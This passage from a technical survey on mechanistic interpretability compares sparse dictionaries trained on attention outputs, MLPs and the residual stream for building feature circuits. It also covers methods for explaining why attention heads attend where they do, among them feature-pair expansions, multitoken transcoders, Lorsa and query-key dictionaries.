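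These headline results rank methods but don't compare attention outputs with the residual stream. Mueller and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks, including SAEBench and RAVEL, compare one class of methods or cover specific tasks and models. In the fact-editing test by Korznikov and colleagues, trained dictionaries did no better than partly random ones, but the test used only residual dictionaries. No published test has yet compared attention and residual dictionaries on the same known variables in the same model.

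The MIB framework would allow a comparison of attention and residual dictionaries, since each entry in the shared task specifies a location and a way of converting activations. A researcher could enter one dictionary of each kind from the same layer, with the same number of active features, and use each to change the same variable at the repeated name. The comparison should include a supervised dictionary at each site, because a variable may be easier to edit at one site with any method.

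Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform the indirect-object task with a circuit they specified in advance, and used it to score methods for finding circuits. Training dictionaries on that model's attention outputs and residual stream would avoid the uncertainty about what GPT-2 Small computes. However, such a model may represent its variables more cleanly than an ordinary language model does, so a dictionary's failure there would be more informative than its success.

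## Building circuits from residual-stream or component dictionaries

A feature circuit is a directed graph that explains one behaviour of a model. Its nodes are features, usually at particular token positions, and its edges measure how much one feature changes another between the input and the prediction. Kissane and colleagues traced one such path, from three features in layer 5 to a name mover head. A full circuit needs many more paths, and the analyst has to decide whether to take the nodes from attention, MLP or residual dictionaries, or from a mixture.

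### Scoring a circuit

The usual score compares the whole model with a version in which only the circuit works normally. It needs a single number $m$ for the behaviour, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is" after a plural subject. If $M$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ a circuit with no nodes,

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

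The researcher computes $m(C)$ by setting every node outside the circuit to its mean over the task's prompts, and $m(\varnothing)$ by setting all nodes to their means. If $m$ is 4.0 for the full model, $m(C)$ is 3.3 and $m(\varnothing)$ is 0.5, then faithfulness is $(3.3 - 0.5) / (4.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$.

Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, and its ideal value is 0. If $m$ is 1.2 with the circuit disabled, completeness is $0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2$, so other nodes can produce a fifth of the behaviour on their own.

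Faithfulness in this sense measures whether a set of nodes is enough to produce the behaviour, not whether the labels on those nodes are right. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out nodes that work against the correct answer. A score of exactly 1 can likewise result from two omissions whose effects cancel out.

### Dictionaries at every site

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream together. They trained their own dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and took those for Gemma 2 2B from Gemma Scope. They wrote each activation as the sum of its features and the error term, and treated both as nodes. Since the parts add up to the original activation, the model's computation doesn't change.

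To find the circuit for subject–verb agreement, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt ("The teacher") and a patch prompt ("The teachers"), and record every feature activation and error term.
2. Estimate each node's indirect effect, which is the change in $m$ on the clean prompt if that node alone took its value from the patch prompt.
3. Average the effects over many pairs of prompts and keep the nodes above a threshold.
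4. Estimate the effect along each edge between the remaining nodes, and keep the edges above a second threshold.

Computing the second step exactly would take one run of the model per node, so they use gradients:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) .$$

If a feature for plural nouns goes from 0 to 2.5 and the gradient is 0.4, its estimated effect is 1.0. A single gradient underestimates the effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between the two values.

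About 100 features explained more than half of the behaviour in Pythia, and about 500 did in Gemma. Explaining half with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. These scores come from new prompts and leave out the first third of the model, where nodes tend to respond to particular words that the new prompts don't contain. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the features nearest the input.

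In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where a clause separates the subject from its verb, Pythia and Gemma both detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and then detect the boundaries of the clause. At the end of the clause, attention moves the information about the subject to the last token, where other features promote the matching verb. Gemma also has features that track whether a noun phrase is singular or plural until the phrase ends. To keep the circuits small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues used 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuits cover the most influential part of the mechanism, but most of the behaviour depends on further nodes.

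Removing just a few nodes from their circuits still eliminated the models' performance on agreement. The two results are compatible if the computation runs in series, because removing one step would then stop the computation, and restoring it would require every step.

Marks and colleagues also used the circuits to edit a classifier. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They found 67 features in the Pythia version's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. On a balanced test set, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while removing random features had no effect. In Gemma the same edit raised accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, and retraining the classifier's last layer then raised it to 95.0%. These results support their labels for the features as a group, but don't show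 how much the features from each site contributed.

### How much the error nodes carry

The Pythia dictionaries allow a comparison of errors across sites in a single model. The ranges cover all six layers.

| Site | Variance unexplained | L0 | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 8–17% | 127–215 | 0.01–0.05 | 93–99% |
| MLP output | 1–15% | 5–160 | 0.06–0.15 | 88–99% |
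| Residual stream | 4–15% | 54–108 | 0.24–0.58 | 92–97% |

The residual dictionaries raise the loss roughly ten times as much as the attention dictionaries, even though the share of variance unexplained is similar and loss recovered is nearly the same. This is a real case of the misleading denominator described earlier, with an invented example, in the comparison of reconstruction quality.

The figures are also evidence about why the published suites rank the sites differently. Marks and colleagues trained these attention dictionaries after $W_O$, and Pythia has no second normalisation. Attention still has the lower delta loss, as in Gemma, so that result requires neither training before $W_O$ nor a second normalisation, as Gemma has. The test isn't clean, because the attention dictionaries have about twice as many active features and the model is tiny.

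Deleting the residual error nodes from an agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B destroys its performance. Marks and colleagues found that performance without these nodes stayed low however many features they added, and that removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. Residual losses can accumulate because a signal passes through a residual node after every block. If each of six residual dictionaries loses a tenth of the signal it receives, $0.9^6$, or 53%, of the original signal remains.

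Error nodes also make circuits look smaller than they are. A feature node is a single number, while an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector with 512 coordinates, yet each counts as one node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes can't be compared fairly with neurons, so they also report scores without them. If a circuit has important error nodes, an analyst can locate the unexplained part of the computation but can't say what it does.

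### Tracing back through frozen attention

Direct feature attribution (DFA) splits an attention feature's activation by head and source token. Kissane and colleagues extend it by applying it recursively. The value vector that a head reads at source position $s$ is a linear function of the residual stream there, provided the scale $\rho_s$ of the normalisation stays fixed. The stream is in turn a sum of earlier layers' outputs, and each earlier attention output has its own dictionary. An earlier feature $j$, with direction $d_j$ in the head outputs, therefore contributes

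$$A^k_{t,s}\;\; w_{i,k} \cdot W_V^k\, \frac{W_O\, d_j}{\rho_s}\;\; f_j(s)$$

to feature $i$ at position $t$ through head $k$. Here $W_V^k$ is the head's value matrix, including any learned gain from the normalisation, and $W_O$ belongs to the earlier layer. If the attention weight is 0.8, the product in the middle is 0.5 and feature $j$ has activation 5, the contribution is 2.0. For a feature whose activation before the ReLU is 2.5, that path supplies 80%. The analyst then repeats the calculation for feature $j$, and continues back towards the embeddings.

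Recursion stops at an MLP because its output depends on all its inputs together. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by replacing each MLP of GPT-2 Small with a transcoder, a sparse network like an SAE that reads the MLP's input and predicts its output. An upstream feature $i$ contributes to a transcoder feature $j$ by its activation times a weight, which is the dot product of $i$'s decoder direction with $j$'s encoder row. Apart from normalisation, this weight is the same on every input, whereas a connection through the original MLP changes with whatever else is active.

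Ge and colleagues link the nodes of their graph using an equation that expresses the residual stream as a sum of features from the embedding, attention outputs and MLP outputs, plus error terms. An edge therefore runs directly from the layer that writes a feature to the layer that reads it, however far apart they are. They also trained dictionaries on the residual stream, but the equation doesn't use those.

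They build a circuit in one forward and one backward pass. After fixing the attention patterns, they delete every error term and work backwards from a prediction or any feature they want to explain. A node's attribution is its activation times the gradient of the target. When the attribution falls below a threshold, they immediately stop the gradient at that node, so paths through it don't count towards the attributions of earlier nodes.

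Stopping the gradient early can change the ranking of nodes. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the target through a node that stays in the circuit and a total of 3 through ten nodes that are each too weak to keep. Ordinary pruning calculates all attributions first, so it would credit the feature with 4, even though only 1 of that remains in the final graph. On 20 indirect-object prompts, stopping the gradient early consistently recovered more of the prediction than ordinary pruning at the same circuit size.

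Because the graph is linear, the attributions of its starting nodes add up to the target's activation. Ge and colleagues can therefore score a circuit without ablating anything, which avoids activating the backup heads. The score is exact for a model with transcoders, frozen attention and no error terms. Only an intervention on the original model can show whether it depends on the same paths.

In one of their examples, an attention feature in layer 1 is active inside square brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature from the first MLP supplies about 104% of the attention feature's activation at the 1s, 103% at the 2 and 314% at the 3. The shares can exceed 100% because a closing-bracket feature subtracts from the total. One head carries 84% of the positive contributions on average. A residual feature for "inside brackets" would have the same label but would not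 show the subtraction or the head.

Their indirect-object circuits agree with Kissane and colleagues' finding about "and". When "Mary" comes after "and", the model uses features for an entity in that position. When "Mary" comes first, it uses features for the text's main topic. The same heads appear in both circuits, but with completely different features, so a circuit of heads alone would not show the difference. The detailed interpretation is based on only two prompts.

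### Circuits from the residual stream alone

Kim, Kim and colleagues (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, NeurIPS 2025) build circuits from residual-stream dictionaries alone. They studied three vision transformers: a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. These models split an image into hundreds of tokens, and a graph with a node for every feature at every token would be unreadable. The researchers therefore average each feature over all tokens, and they connect features only between adjacent layers.

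The method starts with the last-layer features that matter most for the predicted class, then works backward one layer at a time, adding the features with the strongest edges to those already chosen. The evaluation used 1,500 ImageNet images, averaging faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and capping scores at 100%.

| How the features were chosen | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
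| By total effect, plain gradients | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| By edges to chosen features, plain gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| By edges to chosen features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Kim and colleagues report that correcting noisy gradients raises faithfulness from 52.2% to 82.3% in CLIP, or to about 1.6 times its original value. In ViT and DINOv2, it rises to about 1.3 times its original value. Both the corrected and uncorrected versions use residual dictionaries, so these gains aren't evidence that residual circuits are more faithful than component circuits.

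The method's advantages are speed and simplicity. It takes a few seconds per image, and nothing can bypass the residual stream. The cost is that an edge doesn't show how one feature led to the next. If $d_u$ is the direction of a feature before a block and $w_d$ the encoder row of a feature after it, the strength of the connection at one token position is

$$w_d \cdot \left( I + J_{\text{attn}} + J_{\text{MLP}} \right) d_u ,$$

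where the two $J$ matrices describe how the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP respond to a small change in the stream. The identity matrix $I$ stands for information that simply stays where it is. Terms of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 give a strength of 1.0, and so do terms of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. In the first case the block did almost nothing, and in the second the attention layer did nearly all the work. An analyst could separate the terms by stopping the gradient through each component in turn.

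Averaging over tokens would probably cause more trouble in text than in images. Neighbouring image patches often contain the same thing, but in the indirect-object task the answer depends on which name appears where.

### Counting the same signal twice

A graph with both component and residual dictionaries contains the same information several times, because a residual feature is partly the sum of component features already in the graph. Suppose an attention feature A writes 2 units along some direction and an MLP feature M in the same block writes 1. Later blocks don't change the component along that direction, which contributes a logit difference of 3 at the model's output. The residual dictionaries after this block and the next each have one feature for the direction, R1 and R2. Let every node's mean be zero.

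| Node | Activation | Fall in logit difference when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A (attention) | 2 | 2 |
| M (MLP) | 1 | 1 |
| R1 (residual, after this block) | 3 | 3 |
| R2 (residual, after the next block) | 3 | 3 |

The effects add up to 9, three times the actual logit difference. An analyst who summed them by site would conclude that the residual stream produces two thirds of the behaviour, although A and M produced all of it. Ranking the nodes by effect would put both residual copies first, and a threshold of 1.5 would keep them and discard M.

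Marks and colleagues define edge weights in a way that avoids this. They measure the effect of an upstream node $u$ on the metric through a downstream node $d$, while holding every node between them fixed. With the gradient that ignores intermediate nodes written as $\nabla_{u,\text{stop}}$, the weight is approximately

$$\nabla_d m \;\cdot\; \nabla_{u,\text{stop}}\, d \;\cdot\; (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}) .$$

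If the change from clean to patch switches A and M on, the edge values in the example are 2 from A to R1, 1 from M to R1 and 3 from R1 to R2. A has no direct edge to the output, because its whole effect passes through R1. The analyst can add effects across any set of nodes that the signal crosses once, such as A and M together or R1 alone, but not across the whole graph.

Double counting makes the circuit larger, because every copy has to be present, but it doesn't raise faithfulness. A circuit that includes A, M and R2 but not R1 has a faithfulness of 0, because R1 is held at its mean and blocks the signal. If the graph has no residual nodes, A and M alone give a faithfulness of 1.

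Component graphs can have overlapping effects as well. If A also activates M, the total effect of A includes everything that passes through M.

### Circuits of neurons

The comparison with neurons depends heavily on which neurons a researcher uses. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work used the coordinates of an MLP's output. They used the MLP's hidden activations instead. The non-linear function acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which is a reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons.

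Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, using Llama Scope's dictionaries for comparison. At similar faithfulness, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. The hidden-activation circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until the researchers changed the attribution method.

The new method, RelP, needs one backward pass instead of ten. It freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and part of the MLP's non-linearity. It also halves the gradient where Llama's MLPs multiply two quantities computed from the same input, because multiplying gradients by inputs would otherwise count the product twice. If the quantities are 2 and 3, the total credit would be $2 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 = 12$ for a product of 6.

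With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAEs. RelP helped MLP dictionaries slightly but did not help residual dictionaries. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, hidden activations also performed close to SAEs, and dictionaries with 65,000 features did about as well as those with 16,000.

The tie is more favourable to neurons than it looks, because the SAE circuits could include error terms as nodes, while neurons have no error term. But a circuit of 200 MLP neurons leaves the attention layers running normally, so it can't show how information about the subject's number reached the verb.

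Scores for different sites have different baselines for the same reason. Suppose $m$ is 4 in the full model, 0 with the whole residual stream set to its mean, and 1.5 with only the attention outputs set to their mean. A circuit that brings $m$ to 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75 at the residual site and 0.6 at the attention site. A gap like this is plausible for prompts such as "The parents", where the subject is the last token and the MLPs may need little input from attention.

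Arora and colleagues also examined which layers contain the coordinates with the highest attributions. For MLP hidden activations, these coordinates were spread fairly evenly across layers. For MLP outputs they were concentrated in the last two layers, and for the residual stream they were more common in later layers. Attention outputs followed no clear pattern, with unusually high scores in particular layers. A single threshold for the whole model would therefore select most of its attention nodes from a few layers.

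This may reflect the task, since agreement across a clause requires moving the subject's number only once or twice. It could also come from differences in scale or from the arbitrary coordinates of attention outputs. The measurement used raw coordinates and the older attribution method, so it doesn't establish that attention dictionary features are equally uneven. Ablating whole attention layers one at a time would show whether the high-scoring layers matter more.

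For edges between MLP neurons, direct effects worked better than total effects, which include paths through other neurons. But passing 80% faithfulness still took about 100,000 edges among the top 1,000 neurons, which is too many for a person to read. In a case study on the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons by hand from a circuit of 257.

### One mechanism, three graphs

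Published circuits differ in model, task and attribution method, so comparing their sizes doesn't isolate the effect of where the dictionaries are trained, but a hypothetical example can. Suppose that every dictionary is perfect and that a model with layers 0 to 5 handles "The athlete that the managers like" in three steps. The MLP in layer 1 detects a singular noun at "athlete", a head in layer 4 copies that information to the last token, and the MLP in layer 5 promotes "does".

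| Dictionaries | Nodes | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP outputs | 3 | Layer 1 detects the number, layer 4 moves it, layer 5 uses it |
| Residual stream | 5 | The number is at "athlete" after layers 1, 2 and 3, and at the last token after layer 4; a feature for "does" follows after layer 5 |
| All three | 8 | Both accounts, joined by edges |

The residual graph still shows that attention moved the noun's number in layer 4, because nothing else in a transformer moves information between token positions. It doesn't show which head moved it, or whether attention or the MLP produced "does" in layer 5. If the analyst averages over tokens, the graph no longer shows the move either, and the feature for a singular noun seems to stay active from layer 1 to layer 4. All three graphs have a faithfulness of 1, so the score can't be used to choose between them.

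## Explaining why attention looks where it does

None of those three graphs shows why the head in layer 4 attended to "athlete" rather than "managers". The same head might attend to the wrong noun in a differently worded sentence. To predict when that would happen, an analyst has to know what in the queries and keys made the head attend to one noun over the other.

### One output, two explanations

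Suppose there are two versions of this head, where the first attends to the subject of the main clause and the second attends to the first noun in the sentence. In "The athlete that the managers like", both attend to "athlete". Let the first coordinate of the queries and keys stand for "main subject" and the second for "first noun", with the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ already included.

| Rule | Query at "like" | Key at "athlete" | Key at "managers" | Scores | Attention weights |
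|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | $(2.2,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | 2.2 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| First noun | $(0,\ 2.2)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | 2.2 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 |

If the value vectors are $(1, 0)$ for the singular noun and $(0, 1)$ for the plural one, both versions output $(0.9,\ 0.1)$. An attention dictionary therefore activates the same features to the same degree for both. DFA doesn't distinguish them either, because it takes the attention weights as given. But the versions would differ on "Behind the managers, the athlete", where the first would attend to "athlete" and the second to "managers".

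In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues also conclude from experience that features from attention outputs don't help explain how attention patterns form. The team had added such features to its circuit graphs to show the layer and token where each attention step happened. The features helped less than expected because they were often easy to guess from the rest of the graph.

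### Expanding a score into feature pairs

A residual dictionary can help because queries and keys are both computed from the residual stream. With the normalisation scales $\rho_t$ and $\rho_s$ held fixed, the score of one head before the softmax is

$$e_{t,s} = c(r_t, r_s), \qquad c(x, y) = \frac{x^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, y}{\rho_t\, \rho_s \sqrt{d_h}} .$$

This is linear in each of its two inputs. Replacing each residual vector by its features, decoder bias and error term, $r = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon$, and multiplying out gives

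$$e_{t,s} = \underbrace{\sum_i \sum_j f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\; c(d_i, d_j)}_{\text{feature pairs}} + \;\text{bias terms}\; + \underbrace{c(\varepsilon_t, \hat{r}_s) + c(\hat{r}_t, \varepsilon_s) + c(\varepsilon_t, \varepsilon_s)}_{\text{error terms}} .$$

With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,500 feature pairs, 101 other terms that involve the bias but no error, and 103 terms that involve an error.

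Suppose the active features at "like" are "end of a relative clause" (activation 2) and "verb" (activation 1), and those at "athlete" are "main subject" (3) and "noun" (2). For each pair of features, one from each token, the table shows the product of their activations and an invented value of $c(d_i, d_j)$.

| | "main subject" at "athlete" | "noun" at "athlete" |
|---|---|---|
| "end of a relative clause" at "like" | $2 \times 3 \times 0.4 = 2.4$ | $2 \times 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ |
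| "verb" at "like" | $1 \times 3 \times (-0.1) = -0.3$ | $1 \times 2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ |

The pairs add up to 4.3. If the error terms add 0.1 and the bias terms are zero, the score is 4.4.

The second-largest entry, 1.8, does not affect the choice between the nouns. "Managers" is a noun too, so with the same activation for "noun" and no other active feature or error, its score is $0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2$. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, and the difference here is also 2.2, which again gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. That difference is the sum of the 2.4 and $-0.3$ from "main subject" and the 0.1 of error. An analyst who ranks pairs by size at the attended token alone would give "noun" much of the credit for the choice.

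Gemma and Llama rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on token position, so $c$ also depends on the distance between $t$ and $s$. The expansion also misses anything the dictionary fails to capture. Error terms mattered little on the one path that Kissane and colleagues split in this way, but they may matter more for other heads.

### Feature pairs in a working model

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They first had to find which heads to explain. A signal that crosses five layers of 12 heads can pass through any one head or none in each layer, which allows $13^5$, or about 370,000, routes. They avoided tracing all these routes by placing a residual dictionary at every layer, so that each edge in their graph crossed only one attention layer.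 They then calculated each head's share of the edge.

Dictionaries on the attention outputs would also break up the routes. Kamath and colleagues tried them and found that the dictionaries' errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. They give no figures, but this is a reason to choose the residual stream. With that choice, however, steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, so a connection may hold only for the prompt under study.

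One of their examples, from a real model, parallels the two versions of the head above. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing backwards, they found a "plausible properties" feature in the first case and a "discordant statements" feature in the second. Both features received strong input from fairly similar features on the "banana" token, so what the heads moved did not explain the difference.

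Different heads carried the information. In one set, pairs of yellow and banana features raised the attention score and pairs of red and banana features lowered it, while in the other set these effects were reversed. To test this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in these heads' queries, without changing the text. Attention to "banana" fell in the first set and rose in the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished $18 + 5 = 23$ from $18 + 6 = 23$.

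In a second experiment, the model reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". Kamath and colleagues removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only from the keys of the heads that carried the name (roughly 3% to 10% of all heads). The model then predicted generic names for aunts. Because the values still contained "Sally", this is good evidence that the features affected where the heads attended. Other heads partly compensated for the change. When the researchers froze those heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

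The examples use selected prompts, so they show that the method can work but don't establish how often it does. On a multiple-choice question, a "correct answer" feature explained why heads attended to the correct option, and moving that feature to a wrong option changed the model's answer. But error nodes hid how the model had worked out which option was correct. The method also doesn't automatically find the terms that keep attention away from other tokens, so the researchers looked for those by hand.

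### Reading attention from the weights

Apart from the normalisation scales, $c(d_i, d_j)$ depends only on the weights, so an analyst can estimate it without running the model on any text. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* tabulates such feature pairs for layer 13, using a dictionary of 16,000 features from layer 12. The tables for what the heads move were easier to interpret than those for where they attend.

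*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* applies this calculation systematically to Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. It treats each feature as a query, scores it against every other feature as a key, and applies a softmax over the whole dictionary. The paper calls a feature a "query specialist" if it gives more than 95% of its attention to ten features in at least one head, and a "key hub" if it receives on average more than 25% of the attention of its ten strongest queries. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of features are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, compared with 10% and 1% in Llama.

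Those shares describe an artificial competition, because the study normalises each direction separately. This gives a single feature the length of a full residual vector, which in real text it would share with dozens of others. Normalisation hardly changes the ranking of features. Across eight layers of Gemma 2 9B, the average rank correlation with unnormalised scores was between 0.88 and 0.99. But normalisation may still change how many features pass a fixed threshold.

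The study therefore tested its predictions on text:

1. Take up to 100 flagged features per layer, each with the Neuronpedia prompt on which it is most active.
2. Pair each with a feature that fails both criteria in every head, has a decoder norm within 5% of the first one's, and is active at the same token of the same prompt.
3. Set each feature to zero in turn, which subtracts its contribution from the residual stream.
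4. Measure attention in the next layer, in the head where the flagged feature has its highest score.

For query specialists, the measure is the KL divergence between the attention patterns at that token before and after the change. For key hubs, it is the difference in average attention from later tokens to the feature's position.

| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Median effect, by layer | KL of 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.0001 to 0.0029 of attention |
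| Median ratio to the paired feature | 43 to 2,161 | 9 to 37 |
| Share of pairs with a larger effect than the paired feature | 93% to 100% | 88% to 98% |

The query effects are large enough to matter. For scale, if a head attends to only two tokens, moving the weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a KL of 0.037. The key effects are much smaller in absolute terms, partly because they are averaged over 50 to 80 later tokens, and that position may be irrelevant to most of them.

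The ratios are harder to interpret because each flagged feature is at its peak on its own best prompt, while its partner is merely active there, and the study mentions no matching of activation strength. If the flagged feature is ten times as active, removing it subtracts a vector ten times as long. For small subtractions, KL grows with the square of the vector's length, and the change in average attention grows in proportion to the length. The ratios would therefore be about 100 for queries and 10 for keys even if both directions mattered equally. The typical ratio for queries was near 100, so a difference in activation could account for much of the result, though it would have to be far larger than tenfold to explain a ratio of 2,161. Subtracting vectors of equal length would settle the question.

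Another finding doesn't depend on the pairing. In both Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls with a period of two layers, matching the alternation between local and full attention. Llama, which doesn't alternate, shows no such pattern. So the weights reflect how a model's attention is organised, even if the size of a typical feature's effect is uncertain.

### Multitoken transcoders

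Some researchers replace the attention layer itself with sparse parts. In a multitoken transcoder, which Jermyn and colleagues developed, each feature has a source and a destination. An encoder computes the activation $g_j(s)$ from the residual stream at source token $s$. The feature then moves along a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, with a learned weight $\lambda_{j,h}$ for each head, and a decoder writes it at the destination:

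$$g'_j(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \Big( \sum_h \lambda_{j,h}\, A^h_{t,s} \Big)\, g_j(s), \qquad \hat{a}_t = b + \sum_j g'_j(t)\, d_j .$$

If a feature has activation 4 at "athlete" and a weight of 0.5 on each of two heads that attend to that token with attention 0.9 and 0.3, its activation at the attending token is $(0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3) \times 4 = 2.4$. Unlike an attention SAE feature, this feature has fixed heads and a separate activation at the token where the information started.

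The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clean attention patterns, including one that attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Restricting each feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same error, and the features looked worse. This supports the idea of attention superposition, in which models spread a single operation over several heads.

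The method still takes the attention patterns $A^h$ from the original model, so it shows where information goes and which heads carry it, but not why those heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They had also tried to train a wide replacement layer with its own queries and keys. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the team could not overcome the training difficulties.

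### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, got a similar replacement layer to train. Their method, Lorsa, uses thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction $w_v$ of the layer's input $x$ and writes one direction $w_o$:

$$z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\, (w^h_v \cdot x_s), \qquad \hat{a}_t = \sum_{h \in \text{top } K} z^h_t\, w^h_o .$$

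Lorsa computes its attention weights from its own query and key matrices. Training minimises the squared error between the attention layer's real output and Lorsa's reconstruction, $\hat{a}_t$. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 original heads in each layer, and 128 of them are active per token.

On Pythia-160M, Lorsa and attention SAEs had about equal automatic interpretability scores. Lorsa was better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and tied in 15. One Lorsa head performs induction only for "you", a function that two heads share almost equally in the original model. According to the appendix, about half of the Lorsa heads correspond mainly to one original head and the rest to two or more, but according to the main text, only 25% are spread over several heads.

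The decomposition can be very fine. In "36+62=", for example, three Lorsa heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and 36 is the only number that fits all three.

Lorsa's queries and keys are less cleanly separated by head. He et al. wanted each head to have simple queries and keys, but performance dropped sharply when these had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or when there were fewer distinct query-key circuits than original heads. To save parameters, the 32,000 Lorsa heads in a Llama layer share 256 query-key circuits, and heads that share a circuit sometimes have no clear connection to each other. Most Lorsa heads were inactive despite a search over training settings, although the initialisation from *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* also reduces dead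 units in replacement layers. Early attempts to find Lorsa heads in one layer that shape the queries or keys of heads in another failed. Lorsa's errors also correlate with those of SAEs for the same layer, both in which tokens they affect and in their direction.

A further problem is that Lorsa is trained to match the output, and the two versions of the "athlete" head have the same output on that sentence. Varied text will rule out many false explanations, but some may remain alongside the original one. In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained when its queries and keys started from random values, and 12.4% when the researchers kept the original query and key weights fixed. The best replacement under Lorsa's constraints therefore uses different queries and keys from the model's own. A Lorsa head's reason for attending to a token is a hypothesis about the original model,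 which an analyst should test by changing the original queries or keys.

### Dictionaries for queries and keys

The alternative is to train on the attention pattern directly. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* (2024) uses one dictionary for a head's queries and another for its keys. The product of the two reconstructions has to reproduce the attention pattern. A sparse mask limits which query features can interact with which key features. The method is called bilinear because the attention score is linear in the query and in the key separately.

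This loss does not depend on any part of a query that has no effect on attention. Suppose every key in a text has the value 3 in some coordinate. A query with the value 5 in that coordinate adds 15 to every score, which leaves the attention pattern unchanged after the softmax. An ordinary SAE on the queries would use features to represent that coordinate if it varied between queries, but a dictionary trained on the pattern would not lower its loss by doing so.

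The bilinear paper suggests that this kind of variation is common. It also reports results from ordinary dictionaries trained on queries and keys, which needed up to 16,000 features, about as many as a residual dictionary for the same layer, to reproduce the attention patterns comparably well. The paper takes this as further evidence that much of the variance in head space (the space of a head's queries and keys) is inherited from the residual stream and irrelevant to attention. The number is a rough guide, because little time was spent on these comparison runs and, according to the paper, the training was probably not optimal. If this interpretation is right, low reconstruction error on the residual stream is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured what a particular head responds to.

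Jermyn and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which query feature $i$ may interact only with key feature $i$. With one direction per feature on each side, they struggled to get the normalised error in the pattern down to about 0.25 with few active features. Around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not help. They suspect that a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs can't reproduce the patterns, which is consistent with Lorsa's need for full-size queries and keys. One reason is that an induction head has to compare the identity of the current token with that of many earlier ones, and a single number can't encode which token it is.

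Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, allow components with several dimensions. They find low-rank subspaces that queries and keys share, and an attention score is high when query and key features align within one of them. Some of the subspaces they find in large language models are interpretable.

### Claims that need more than an SAE

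An attention dictionary and DFA together can support the claim that a head moved the noun's number from "athlete", but not that the head attended to "athlete" because it is the subject. If an attention feature switches off after an edit to the prompt, the value at the source token may have changed, or the head may have attended elsewhere. Recomputing DFA with the old attention weights and the new values shows which happened.

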